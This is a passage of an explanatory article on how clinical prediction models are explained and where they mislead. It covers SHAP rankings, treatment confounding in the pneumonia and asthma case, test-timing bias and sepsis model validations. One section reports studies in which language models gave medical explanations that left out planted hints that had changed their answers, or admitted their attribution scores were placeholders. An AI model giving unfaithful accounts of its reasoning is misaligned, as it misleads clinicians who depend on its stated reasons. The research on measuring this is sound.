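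Suppose the ward books the appointment because of the operation. Setting the operation then also changes the appointment, and the causal version gives each factor 2.5. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed, count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The operation must come first, so it gets all 5.

Suppose instead that the surgeon's decision to operate leads to both the operation and the booking. Setting the operation would no longer change the appointment, and the causal version would give all 5 to the appointment. The hospital's records would look exactly the same either way, so the analyst has to know how the ward makes its bookings. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with four diagrams that fit the same data but produce different credits. At a minimum, the analyst needs a partial order of causes and a judgement about whether correlated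 inputs influence each other or share a hidden cause.

Asymmetric values are also sensitive to small changes in the diagram. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, two interchangeable inputs each receive a credit of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow from one to the other, even one of zero strength, the credits change to 0 and 1/2.

These variants can move a cause up the list, but they still divide the model's prediction among its inputs. The operation is given credit because it changes the appointment, which changes the output. If the inputs left out the woman's oestrogen tablets, no variant could list them, however much they had contributed to her clot.

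### One model, three rankings

In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues compared methods on real records for OHDSI, an international network that develops shared software for health-data research. They built a regression with 50 inputs to predict which patients aged 60 or over would die within 90 days of seeing a family doctor. The data covered 289,082 Dutch patients, of whom 1.9% died. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 78% of the time. The researchers then ranked the inputs in three ways.

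| Input | Rank by coefficient | Rank by permutation importance | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goserelin, a hormone drug used for prostate cancer, in the past 30 days | 45 | 27 | 4 |
| Temozolomide, a drug for brain tumours, in the past year | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Infected ulcer of the cornea in the past 30 days | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Disorder of the pelvic blood vessels in the past 30 days | 2 | 2 | 1 |

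The three top-five lists contained nine different inputs. Markus and colleagues expected some disagreement, since the methods measure different things, but they do not explain why goserelin's rank changed so much. The performance measure may have contributed. They scored the shuffled models by accuracy, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would be about 98% accurate, so shuffling could change the score only a little.

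Agreement between ranking methods does not prove that a factor causes the outcome. All three rankings put corneal ulcer in the top two, but an eye infection is unlikely to cause death within 90 days. It more likely marks people who are already frail or ill. Markus and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the inputs as "risk factors".

The SHAP project publishes a similar warning in its own documentation. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg and colleagues simulate customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of everything in it. SHAP's top three inputs were the customer's discount, advertising spending, and the number of bugs the customer had reported.

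None of the three factors was a reliable basis for deciding what to do. Advertising had no effect on renewal, but the company directed more of it at heavy users, who tended to renew anyway. Encountering bugs made customers less likely to renew, but those who reported more bugs renewed more often, because people who needed the product used it more and complained more. Discounts slightly raised renewals, but the model linked them with lower renewals because the sales staff offered them to customers who seemed likely to leave.

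SHAP did recover the true effect of one input, the state of the regional economy. Dillon and colleagues explain that this was because the economy varied independently of the other inputs and of every unmeasured cause. Few entries in a medical record vary so independently, because age, illness and treatment tend to go together. *From principles to practice*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, recommends that any screen showing SHAP values make clear that they describe the model's behaviour and not causal relationships.

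### Asking a language model

A clinician can also give a patient's record to a language model and ask for the risk of embolism and the main factors behind it. The model generates both the estimate and the list of factors one piece of text at a time, using patterns learned from a large amount of writing, including medical writing. A list that begins with recent surgery may be medically sound and still be a poor guide to what affected the estimate. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right, and faithful if it matches what affected the answer.

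Some researchers obtain a ranking from a second model. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of language models that screen for chronic kidney disease, trained a conventional model on the same data and calculated SHAP values for that model. The ranking therefore describes the conventional model, not the language model that does the screening.

Asking the language model itself for attribution scores is no safer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines a non-medical task, deciding whether two database records refer to the same thing. When the researchers asked how a model had arrived at its scores, several replies described the values as "illustrative placeholders" or as the product of a rule of thumb.

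In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) showed that a model's ranked list and its predictions can change separately. They asked a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict acute kidney injury in 300 hospital patients and to rank its top five features. For comparison, they used XGBoost, a conventional model made of many decision trees, and its SHAP values.

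| What the language model received | Correct predictions | Same first item as XGBoost's SHAP list |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 49.0% | 2.3% |
| Data and the SHAP list | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| Data and four solved examples | 68.3% | 1.0% |
| Data, SHAP list and examples | 75.3% | 82.0% |

When given only the SHAP list, the language model repeated much of it but hardly changed its predictions. Solved examples alone improved its predictions a great deal but brought its lists no closer to XGBoost's. Two models can use different information, so the mismatch with XGBoost does not by itself make the language model's lists unfaithful. But because its list can change this much while its predictions barely change, the list is weak evidence of how the model made those predictions.

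### Do the stated reasons match what changed the answer?

A more direct test is to change the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. A helper model listed the facts in each question and wrote new versions, each with one fact removed. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version and measured how much removing the fact shifted the answers. They also counted how often the explanations implied that the fact had mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

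GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The small number of questions makes these scores very uncertain (the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so the order of the three models means little. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, although removing those had much less effect.

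Later studies used newer models and a simpler measure. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered in up to five steps and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. When the researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six other models for the key concepts behind their answers to 150 questions. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, and 19.2% of the time when the concept was a symptom.

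These percentages do not mean that the other reasons were false. A doctor might diagnose an embolism from breathlessness, a swollen leg and a recent operation, and might make the same diagnosis if any one of these were missing, but all three would still be real reasons. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time cannot capture how steps work together, and Bolla and colleagues list leftover clues among the limits of their test.

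The test can also count too many reasons as real. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. They suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the score was also higher where a model gave different answers on repeated runs, and a model that alternates between two options may switch no matter which concept the researchers remove. In their worked example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" changed the answer, even though the printed case summary doesn't mention the syndrome.

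Bolla and colleagues also asked each model the same question ten times and found little overlap between the sets of key concepts it gave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two runs was between 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model. Different wording for the same idea may account for some of this, but a clinician who asked twice could still easily see two different lists beside the same answer.

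Planted hints avoid the problem of leftover clues. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that named a wrong option as correct. Claude chose the wrong option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Without the hint, the models got 86% to 92% of the questions right, so the hint had changed most of these answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, and Claude did so about half the time. Another cue, a set of examples in which the right answer was always option B, did not lead the models to favour B.

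All these studies used multiple-choice exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls the test by Afolabi and colleagues the closest existing attempt to measure faithfulness in clinical reasoning, but notes that nobody has extended it to free-text answers or to records that follow a patient over time.

### What stated reasons can still reveal

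Stated reasons do carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer on a similar case. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would judge a real patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, drawn from data on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer and non-medical topics.

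Explanations raised the accuracy of the guesses for every model by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11% to 37% of the errors. The benefit was largest for diabetes, at about 43%. But most of it did not depend on the explanation coming from the model itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the share of errors removed fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrong after reading the explanation, so explanations that help on average can still be wrong about an individual patient.

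Text that a model writes can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer, so a list of factors written after an estimate cannot have influenced that estimate. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of two models that interpret medical images, editing a detail in the reasoning written before the answer changed 32.5% of previously correct answers in one model and 46.0% in the other.

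A model's answers may also omit information that researchers can detect inside it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) studied 22 models using medical claims graded by the strength of their evidence. A simple statistical tool could partly recover the grades from the models' internal activity, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance. The models' answers were no better than chance when they were asked for the grades directly. The tool relied largely on the wording of the claims, so the result does not show that the models understood the evidence.

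Clinicians may want to know what would have to be different for a prediction to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models this about heart disease cases described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The models usually named a change that reversed their prediction, but it was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, they found it in only 10% to 19% of the heart disease cases. Most of the time the change they named was too small, and the prediction stayed the same when the researchers entered the new values.

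## Why did pneumonia models treat asthma as protective?

Even a list of risk factors that shows exactly how a model works can mislead, because the model may have learned from patients whose treatment had already changed their risk. In the best-known case, several models built from the same American hospital records linked asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients, although doctors consider asthma dangerous for anyone with pneumonia.

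### The hospital records

In the mid-1990s a research group led from Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, where treatment costs less and most people are more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death, using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. Each record held 46 items, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The models performed about equally well. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

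Every patient in the records had been in hospital, so nobody could observe how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, applied a rule-learning program to the same records and listed the same assumption among their limitations. They labelled the program's two answers "low risk" and "high risk" rather than "home" and "hospital".

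Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recalled in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule-learning program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. They attributed this to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. They gave no figures for intensive care admissions. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), a team that included Caruana, wrote more cautiously in *Interpretability, Then What?* that researchers suspect patients with asthma received care earlier. Either kind of extra care would appear in the data as a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

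The asthma rule led the group to decide that its most accurate models, neural networks, were too risky for real patients. The group knew how to correct the asthma problem, but it could not inspect a network to find similar problems, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women if they too received especially vigorous care. It chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let the researchers see the coefficient and change it. The networks were only slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the 14,199 records, but their lead was wide on another of the project's datasets, where the models predicted death or another serious outcome, such as a severe complication. Given one patient who had such an outcome and one who did not, a network gave the first the higher risk 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression.

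### How good treatment hides a danger

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 people with pneumonia. It sends the 100 who have asthma to intensive care and treats the other 900 on an ordinary ward.

| Patients | Number | Deaths in hospital | Deaths if all had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Without asthma | 900 | 90 (10%) | 108 (12%) |

The hospital's records contain the deaths in hospital but not the last column. A model trained on them will learn, correctly, that patients with asthma die half as often as the rest. Suppose the next 1,000 patients are just like these, but the hospital is short of beds and uses the model to choose 100 people to treat at home. The model gives the lowest risk to the 100 with asthma. If they go home, 20 die instead of 5, and total deaths rise from 95 to 110. Sending home 100 people without asthma would raise the total only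 to 97.

This is confounding by treatment, which occurs when patients who look sicker receive more care and that care lowers the risk seen in the data. The usual test, which uses patients set aside from the same hospital, does not reveal the problem because those with asthma will also have been in intensive care. The prediction of 5% will be right for them, and a model that put their risk at 20% would look badly wrong.

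Asking whether asthma is a "cause" does not settle the matter either. If the patients with asthma would otherwise have been like the other 900, asthma lowered their chance of dying in this hospital by getting them into intensive care. In the terms used for the Table 2 fallacy, its total effect is protective, although its direct effect, with treatment held fixed, is harmful. A new admissions policy could make the total effect harmful even if the disease stayed the same.

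The same distortion also affects a list of factors. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting a patient's factors from the one that raises the predicted risk most to the one that lowers it most. Asthma would come near the bottom, so a screen that shows only five or six factors would probably leave it out.

### What an additive model makes visible

For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model, which has the form

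```
log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(creatinine) + …
```

Each f is a curve that shows how much one item raises or lowers the log odds. Software fits the curves using many small decision trees, so a curve can take any shape, including sudden steps. For a yes-or-no item such as asthma, the curve is just two values. People call this a "glass-box" model because they can plot every curve and see everything the model does with that item. The 2015 version also had ten terms for pairs of items, which a reader can plot as heat maps. This version predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression or a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees.

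The model again gave a lower risk to people with asthma, and it did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these two effects had the same explanation as the asthma effect. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured all three effects in the same records, adjusting for the other items, in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

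These effects are much smaller than the one in the invented hospital. For a patient with a 10% risk, 20% lower odds would reduce the risk to 8.2%. But even a small reduction matters near a cut-off. If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 1%, a patient at 1.2% would stay in hospital, while an otherwise identical patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 0.96% and go home.

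The chest pain result may have a different origin. The item appears to be what the 1997 study listed as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia often causes. If so, it is a symptom of pneumonia rather than part of the patient's background. It could still lower the recorded risk, because people in pain may seek care sooner.

### Lower risk in sicker patients

The curves for blood tests show a similar pattern. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a higher level should mean a higher risk of death. In the pneumonia records, however, the risk falls once creatinine passes 5 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues then looked at three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from one American hospital. Together the versions span about three decades, and the newest also let them check which treatments patients had received.

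| Blood test | Risk of death in the newest records | Treatment that becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis, with jumps at 3 and 6 mg/dL |
| Sodium (healthy range 135 to 145 mEq/L) | Starts to fall at 150, and is lower above 155 than at 145 | Water and electrolyte replacement, from about 150 mEq/L |

The fall in risk at high sodium appears in all three versions, and the fall at high creatinine grew stronger between the second version and the third. A model that learned these curves would rate some of the most ill patients as lower risk than people with milder abnormalities, and a hospital that relied on it could move treatment away from those sicker patients.

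The matching thresholds are good evidence that treatment changes the shape of the risk curves, but they do not prove it. Dialysis becomes more common at a creatinine level of 3 mg/dL, yet the risk stays at its highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL. Also, some people with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies could establish the causal link.

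Changes over time support the same conclusion. In the oldest records, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another waste product, increased from 20 to 35 mg/dL. In the newest records, the rise was much smaller, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to better treatment. Sudden increases in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also faded, though one at 80 remained.

### Two tests for the trace of treatment

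*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, listed as an open question whether additive models could help researchers find missing confounders, such as special treatment for patients with asthma. Lengerich and colleagues later answered part of that question with two tests that automatically search the models' curves.

Untreated risk should change smoothly, but doctors often start treatment at a round number. In simulations, a strict rule for starting an effective treatment produced a sudden drop in risk at the threshold. When doctors followed the rule loosely, risk instead rose to a peak and then fell.

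The first test looks for jumps. At each step in a curve, the software replaces the step with a straight ramp between the neighbouring thresholds. It then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes:

```
T = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the ramp
```

The likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the deaths and survivals that occurred. A large positive T means a sudden change fits the data better than a gradual one. In the pneumonia records, for example, the risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure drops below 80.

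The second test looks for humps. The software calculates the slope at each threshold, records only whether it is upward or downward, and searches for a change in direction. It ignores valleys because many blood tests have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides. Since a curve can also jump where there are few patients, the researchers refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients for both tests to see which features of the curve persisted.

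Neither test can detect the asthma problem, because asthma is a yes-or-no item, with no threshold where risk could jump and no slope that could reverse. To spot the problem, someone has to know already that asthma is dangerous. The tests will also miss a treatment that lowers risk across a whole stretch of a curve without leaving a step or a hump.

### Editing the model

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by hand. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They would do the same for chest pain and chronic lung disease if further investigation confirmed their suspicion.

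Wang and colleagues built a tool, GAM Changer, that lets doctors make such edits on screen. It shows how each change affects accuracy overall and in particular groups of patients, and it keeps a history so that users can undo changes. In one case, a physician edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was built from the records of 26,564 children, and its predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that the dip reflected the timing of treatment and flattened it so that the model would not underestimate the risk to feverish children.

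The argument for glass-box models is that people can correct only what they can see. *GAM Changer* (2021), an early paper on the tool, describes an odd pattern in the pneumonia model's age curve. Two less readable models had learned the same pattern, but it was harder to detect in them. The advantage of glass-box models has since narrowed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 24 models and had a language model query them without access to their internals. It found the flaw in 96% of blinded runs, and so did a script written for the purpose. A hospital may therefore be able to find an asthma rule in a neural network, but it still needs to recognise the rule as a mistake and decide what should replace it.

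The expert would need evidence from outside the data to choose that replacement. In the invented hospital, setting the asthma term to zero would raise the predicted risk for patients with asthma from 5% to about 10%, but their true risk at home is 20%. Deleting asthma from the records and retraining is no safer, because the curves for related items, such as wheezing, may change to capture the same information.

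### Answering the wrong question

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that the pneumonia model was right about asthma. It correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Lasko and colleagues fault the 2015 team for adjusting weights instead of pointing out that the original assumption had failed.

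The criticism is slightly unfair, since Caruana and colleagues did write that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not in hospital. But the problem extends beyond the asthma rule, because every curve in the model describes patients in hospital. Suppose another disease carries a 40% risk of death at home and 15% in hospital, where other patients have a 10% risk. The model would correctly show that the disease raises the risk. Experts edit errors that look strange, so they would not think of editing this one, even though the model would understate the danger of going home by more than half.

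The sepsis model has a similar problem. Its records marked whether a child had been treated for sepsis, not whether the child had sepsis, and redrawing the temperature curve does not change that.

In a 2017 medical journal article, Cabitza and colleagues used the asthma case as a warning about machine learning. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues replied in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* (2017) that such problems come from how researchers design and use a study, and can affect any statistical method. Logistic regression learned the asthma effect too, which supports their point.

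If the question was wrong, researchers need to collect different data and predict a different outcome, ideally by estimating each patient's risk with and without hospital care. The cleanest data would come from a trial that randomly sent patients home or to hospital, but Cooper and colleagues judged in 1997 that this would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They planned instead to study records that included both patients treated at home and patients treated in hospital.

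The follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), covered 2,287 patients, some treated at home and some in hospital. It widened the outcome from death to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. A patient with asthma whom intensive care had rescued from respiratory failure would now count as having a bad outcome, while one who was admitted as a precaution and recovered would still count as having a good one.

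The best model, a neural network, would have assigned 394 of the 686 test patients to home treatment. Five of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with five of the 280 (1.8%) whom doctors had treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so the comparison still assumes that they would have done equally well at home. The network also could not estimate separate risks for home and hospital treatment, because the place of treatment was not among its inputs.

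The 2005 team thought the assumption was reasonable for patients at very low risk, and cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. When doctors in that trial could see a mortality model's predictions, they used fewer hospital resources and their patients fared no worse. But the predictions were advice, so the doctors could still admit a patient with asthma whom the model rated as safe.

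## What happens when a model learns how care is delivered instead of what causes disease?

In the pneumonia records, treatment had changed which patients died. Hospitals also shape their data more routinely, because a fact enters a patient's record only if somebody looks for it and writes it down. A model built from records can therefore learn when people seek care, when doctors order tests and which machine took an image. These factors can rank above anything that causes the disease.

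### How a hospital's habits get into a prediction

Lasko and colleagues set the problem out as a causal diagram. At its centre is a chain from causes to disease to effects. In a heart attack, for example, a clot blocks an artery, heart muscle dies, and the patient feels chest pain. Clinicians usually cannot observe this chain directly. They have test results, images, prescriptions, billing codes and notes, which also depend on the site and on decisions about what to record.

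```
causes → disease → effects
disease → outcome to predict
causes, effects → records
site → causes, decisions to record, records
decisions to record → records
```

A site is a place at a particular time, so the same hospital five years later is a different site. The site affects how common the causes of disease are. For example, people in one town may smoke more than people in another. It also affects which patients get a test, when they get it, and which machine the staff use.

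Let C stand for the causes, E for the effects, O for the records, T for the site and Y for the outcome. In the diagram, anyone who knew C and E would learn nothing more about Y from the records or the site. The probability of the outcome is therefore

```
P(Y | O, T) = Σ P(Y | C, E) × P(C, E | O, T)
```

where the sum runs over every combination of causes and effects the patient might have. The first factor describes the disease and is the same everywhere. The second is an inference from the records to the patient's true condition. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to

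```
P(O | C, E, T) × P(C, E | T)
```

P(O | C, E, T) is the chance that this hospital would produce these records for a patient in that condition, so it depends on the hospital's testing habits. P(C, E | T) is how common the condition is among the hospital's patients. The hospital would be irrelevant only if the records revealed the causes and effects exactly. Most models ignore T and estimate P(Y | O), which averages over the hospitals in the training data, so their habits still affect the estimate.

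D-dimer test orders show how much this can matter. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 breathless patients, 70 of whom have a pulmonary embolism. Doctors at Hospital A order the test when they suspect a clot, while Hospital B tests everyone on arrival.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an embolism who get the test | 60 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Patients without an embolism who get the test | 240 of 930 | 930 of 930 |
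| Share of tested patients who have an embolism | 20% | 7% |

A model trained at Hospital A that used only whether a test was ordered would correctly give tested patients a 20% risk. At Hospital B, it would predict 200 embolisms where there are 70, even though the patients and the disease are the same.

The formula makes the optimistic assumption that Y is the true outcome. But models learn from recorded outcomes, and a diagnosis of stroke or sepsis also depends on someone looking for it and writing it down.

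### Strokes that reach the record

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, described a model of stroke whose predictors included accidental injury and colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A colonoscopy does not damage the arteries of the brain. They were concerned about measurement, because health data record both the outcome and the inputs imperfectly.

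Before a stroke appears in the data, the patient has to notice the symptoms and go to a hospital, and a doctor has to make the diagnosis. People who attend bowel screening and have minor injuries treated are probably more likely than others to get that far. If nobody records a stroke that did not happen, then

```
P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(someone records it, given a stroke)
```

Suppose 1,000 people see doctors often and another 1,000 rarely do, and 20 people in each group have strokes, some of them mild. Doctors record 18 of the strokes in the first group and 12 in the second. A model will estimate a risk of 1.8% for the first group and 1.2% for the second, and anything common among people who see doctors often, such as a colonoscopy, will look like a risk factor. As with the asthma effect, testing the model on other patients from the same records will not expose the error.

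The colonoscopy is a care-process feature. The injury is harder to classify. It also reflects the care process, because it shows that the patient goes to hospital when hurt. But an injury can be a cause if a blow to the neck tears an artery that supplies the brain, or a finding if weakness from an earlier, unnoticed stroke made the patient fall.

A clinician who saw "colonoscopy" on a list of stroke risk factors would probably not blame the procedure, but could more easily make the mistake of feeling reassured by a record with little in it. A man who has not seen a doctor for ten years has no colonoscopy, no treated injuries and few diagnoses on record, so his predicted risk is low. A clinic that used these predictions to offer preventive care would favour people who already receive plenty of care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors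 in this way.

### The hour of the blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results of laboratory tests and the timing of those tests predict survival. They used the records of all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 whom two large Boston hospitals saw in one year between 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 kinds of test, they picked one of each patient's results at random and predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended. One model used the result and any flag marking it as high or low. Another used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. Both also included age, sex and race.

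Whether a patient had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, regardless of the result. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were less likely to die. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows how strong the effect of timing can be.

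| White cell count | Circumstances of the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am did worse than those with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick people in the middle of the night, and they seldom repeat a test within a day unless they are worried. Early-morning tests were more often for people already in the hospital, but this explained only part of the pattern.

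In the analysis of paired tests, either the result or the timing improved on survival predictions based on age, sex and race for 174 tests. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). For D-dimer, however, the result predicted survival better than the timing did, and adding the timing did not help.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, so the 68% does not mean that timing would outweigh results in a model that also included diagnoses and drugs. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall over the day, so part of the signal from the hour may be biological. The data are two decades old, and hospitals may have changed when they run tests. But the basic pattern appears elsewhere. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics in New York. Patients in the fourth class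 on the anaesthetists' scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class. Researchers call this informative presence, meaning that the existence of a measurement is evidence about the patient.

A white cell count is a finding, while the hour of the test is a care-process feature. A screen that lists "white cell count" as the top factor may not show which of the two the model used. A doctor who sees a normal result in the record could decide that the software is wrong and ignore a correct warning about the patient's risk. Another doctor might trust the software and look for a blood disorder the patient does not have.

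### Software that follows the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill within hours, so hospitals want a warning before staff would notice it themselves. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because the doctor had recognised the problem.

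In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on patients from outside Epic's own data, and found it less accurate than Epic had claimed. One of them explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis differently from the researchers, using billing codes alone. A billing code shows that the hospital charged for treating sepsis, but it doesn't reliably show when the illness began.

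Researchers later tested the timing directly in 77,582 hospital stays. They measured discrimination, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination was 0.62 when they used every score from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they kept only scores from before the first sign of treatment, as 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reported. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had begun treatment or ordered a related test before the patient met the criteria.

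The fall means that this model's scores were no use for finding sepsis before that hospital's staff did. It does not prove that the model relied only on the doctors' actions, because few measurements exist early in a hospital stay and any model would have less to work with. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the first version gave values from 0.47 to 0.83. TechTarget reported a review by researchers at Northwell Health, covering studies published up to August 2025, in which Epic's sepsis model averaged 0.65.

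Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They compared the health systems using, for each one, the score that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

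| Health system | Discrimination before sepsis criteria | Discrimination before staff acted | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The second version was clearly better than the first, whose discrimination on the same patients was only 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's discrimination fell by no more than 0.03 when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Lactate is a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before staff acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across health systems.

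The model may still learn from earlier signs of suspicion, such as a nurse checking a patient more often. The second version's inputs include nurses' assessments, drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested this version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Its discrimination was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis it was trained on. Discrimination did not fall when they kept only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

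The lactate result is hard to interpret. Another measure of accuracy, which depends partly on how common sepsis is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. This suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained after the restriction, and that those without sepsis were sicker, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart. Discrimination was 0.75 without any restriction on timing among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are also sicker than average.

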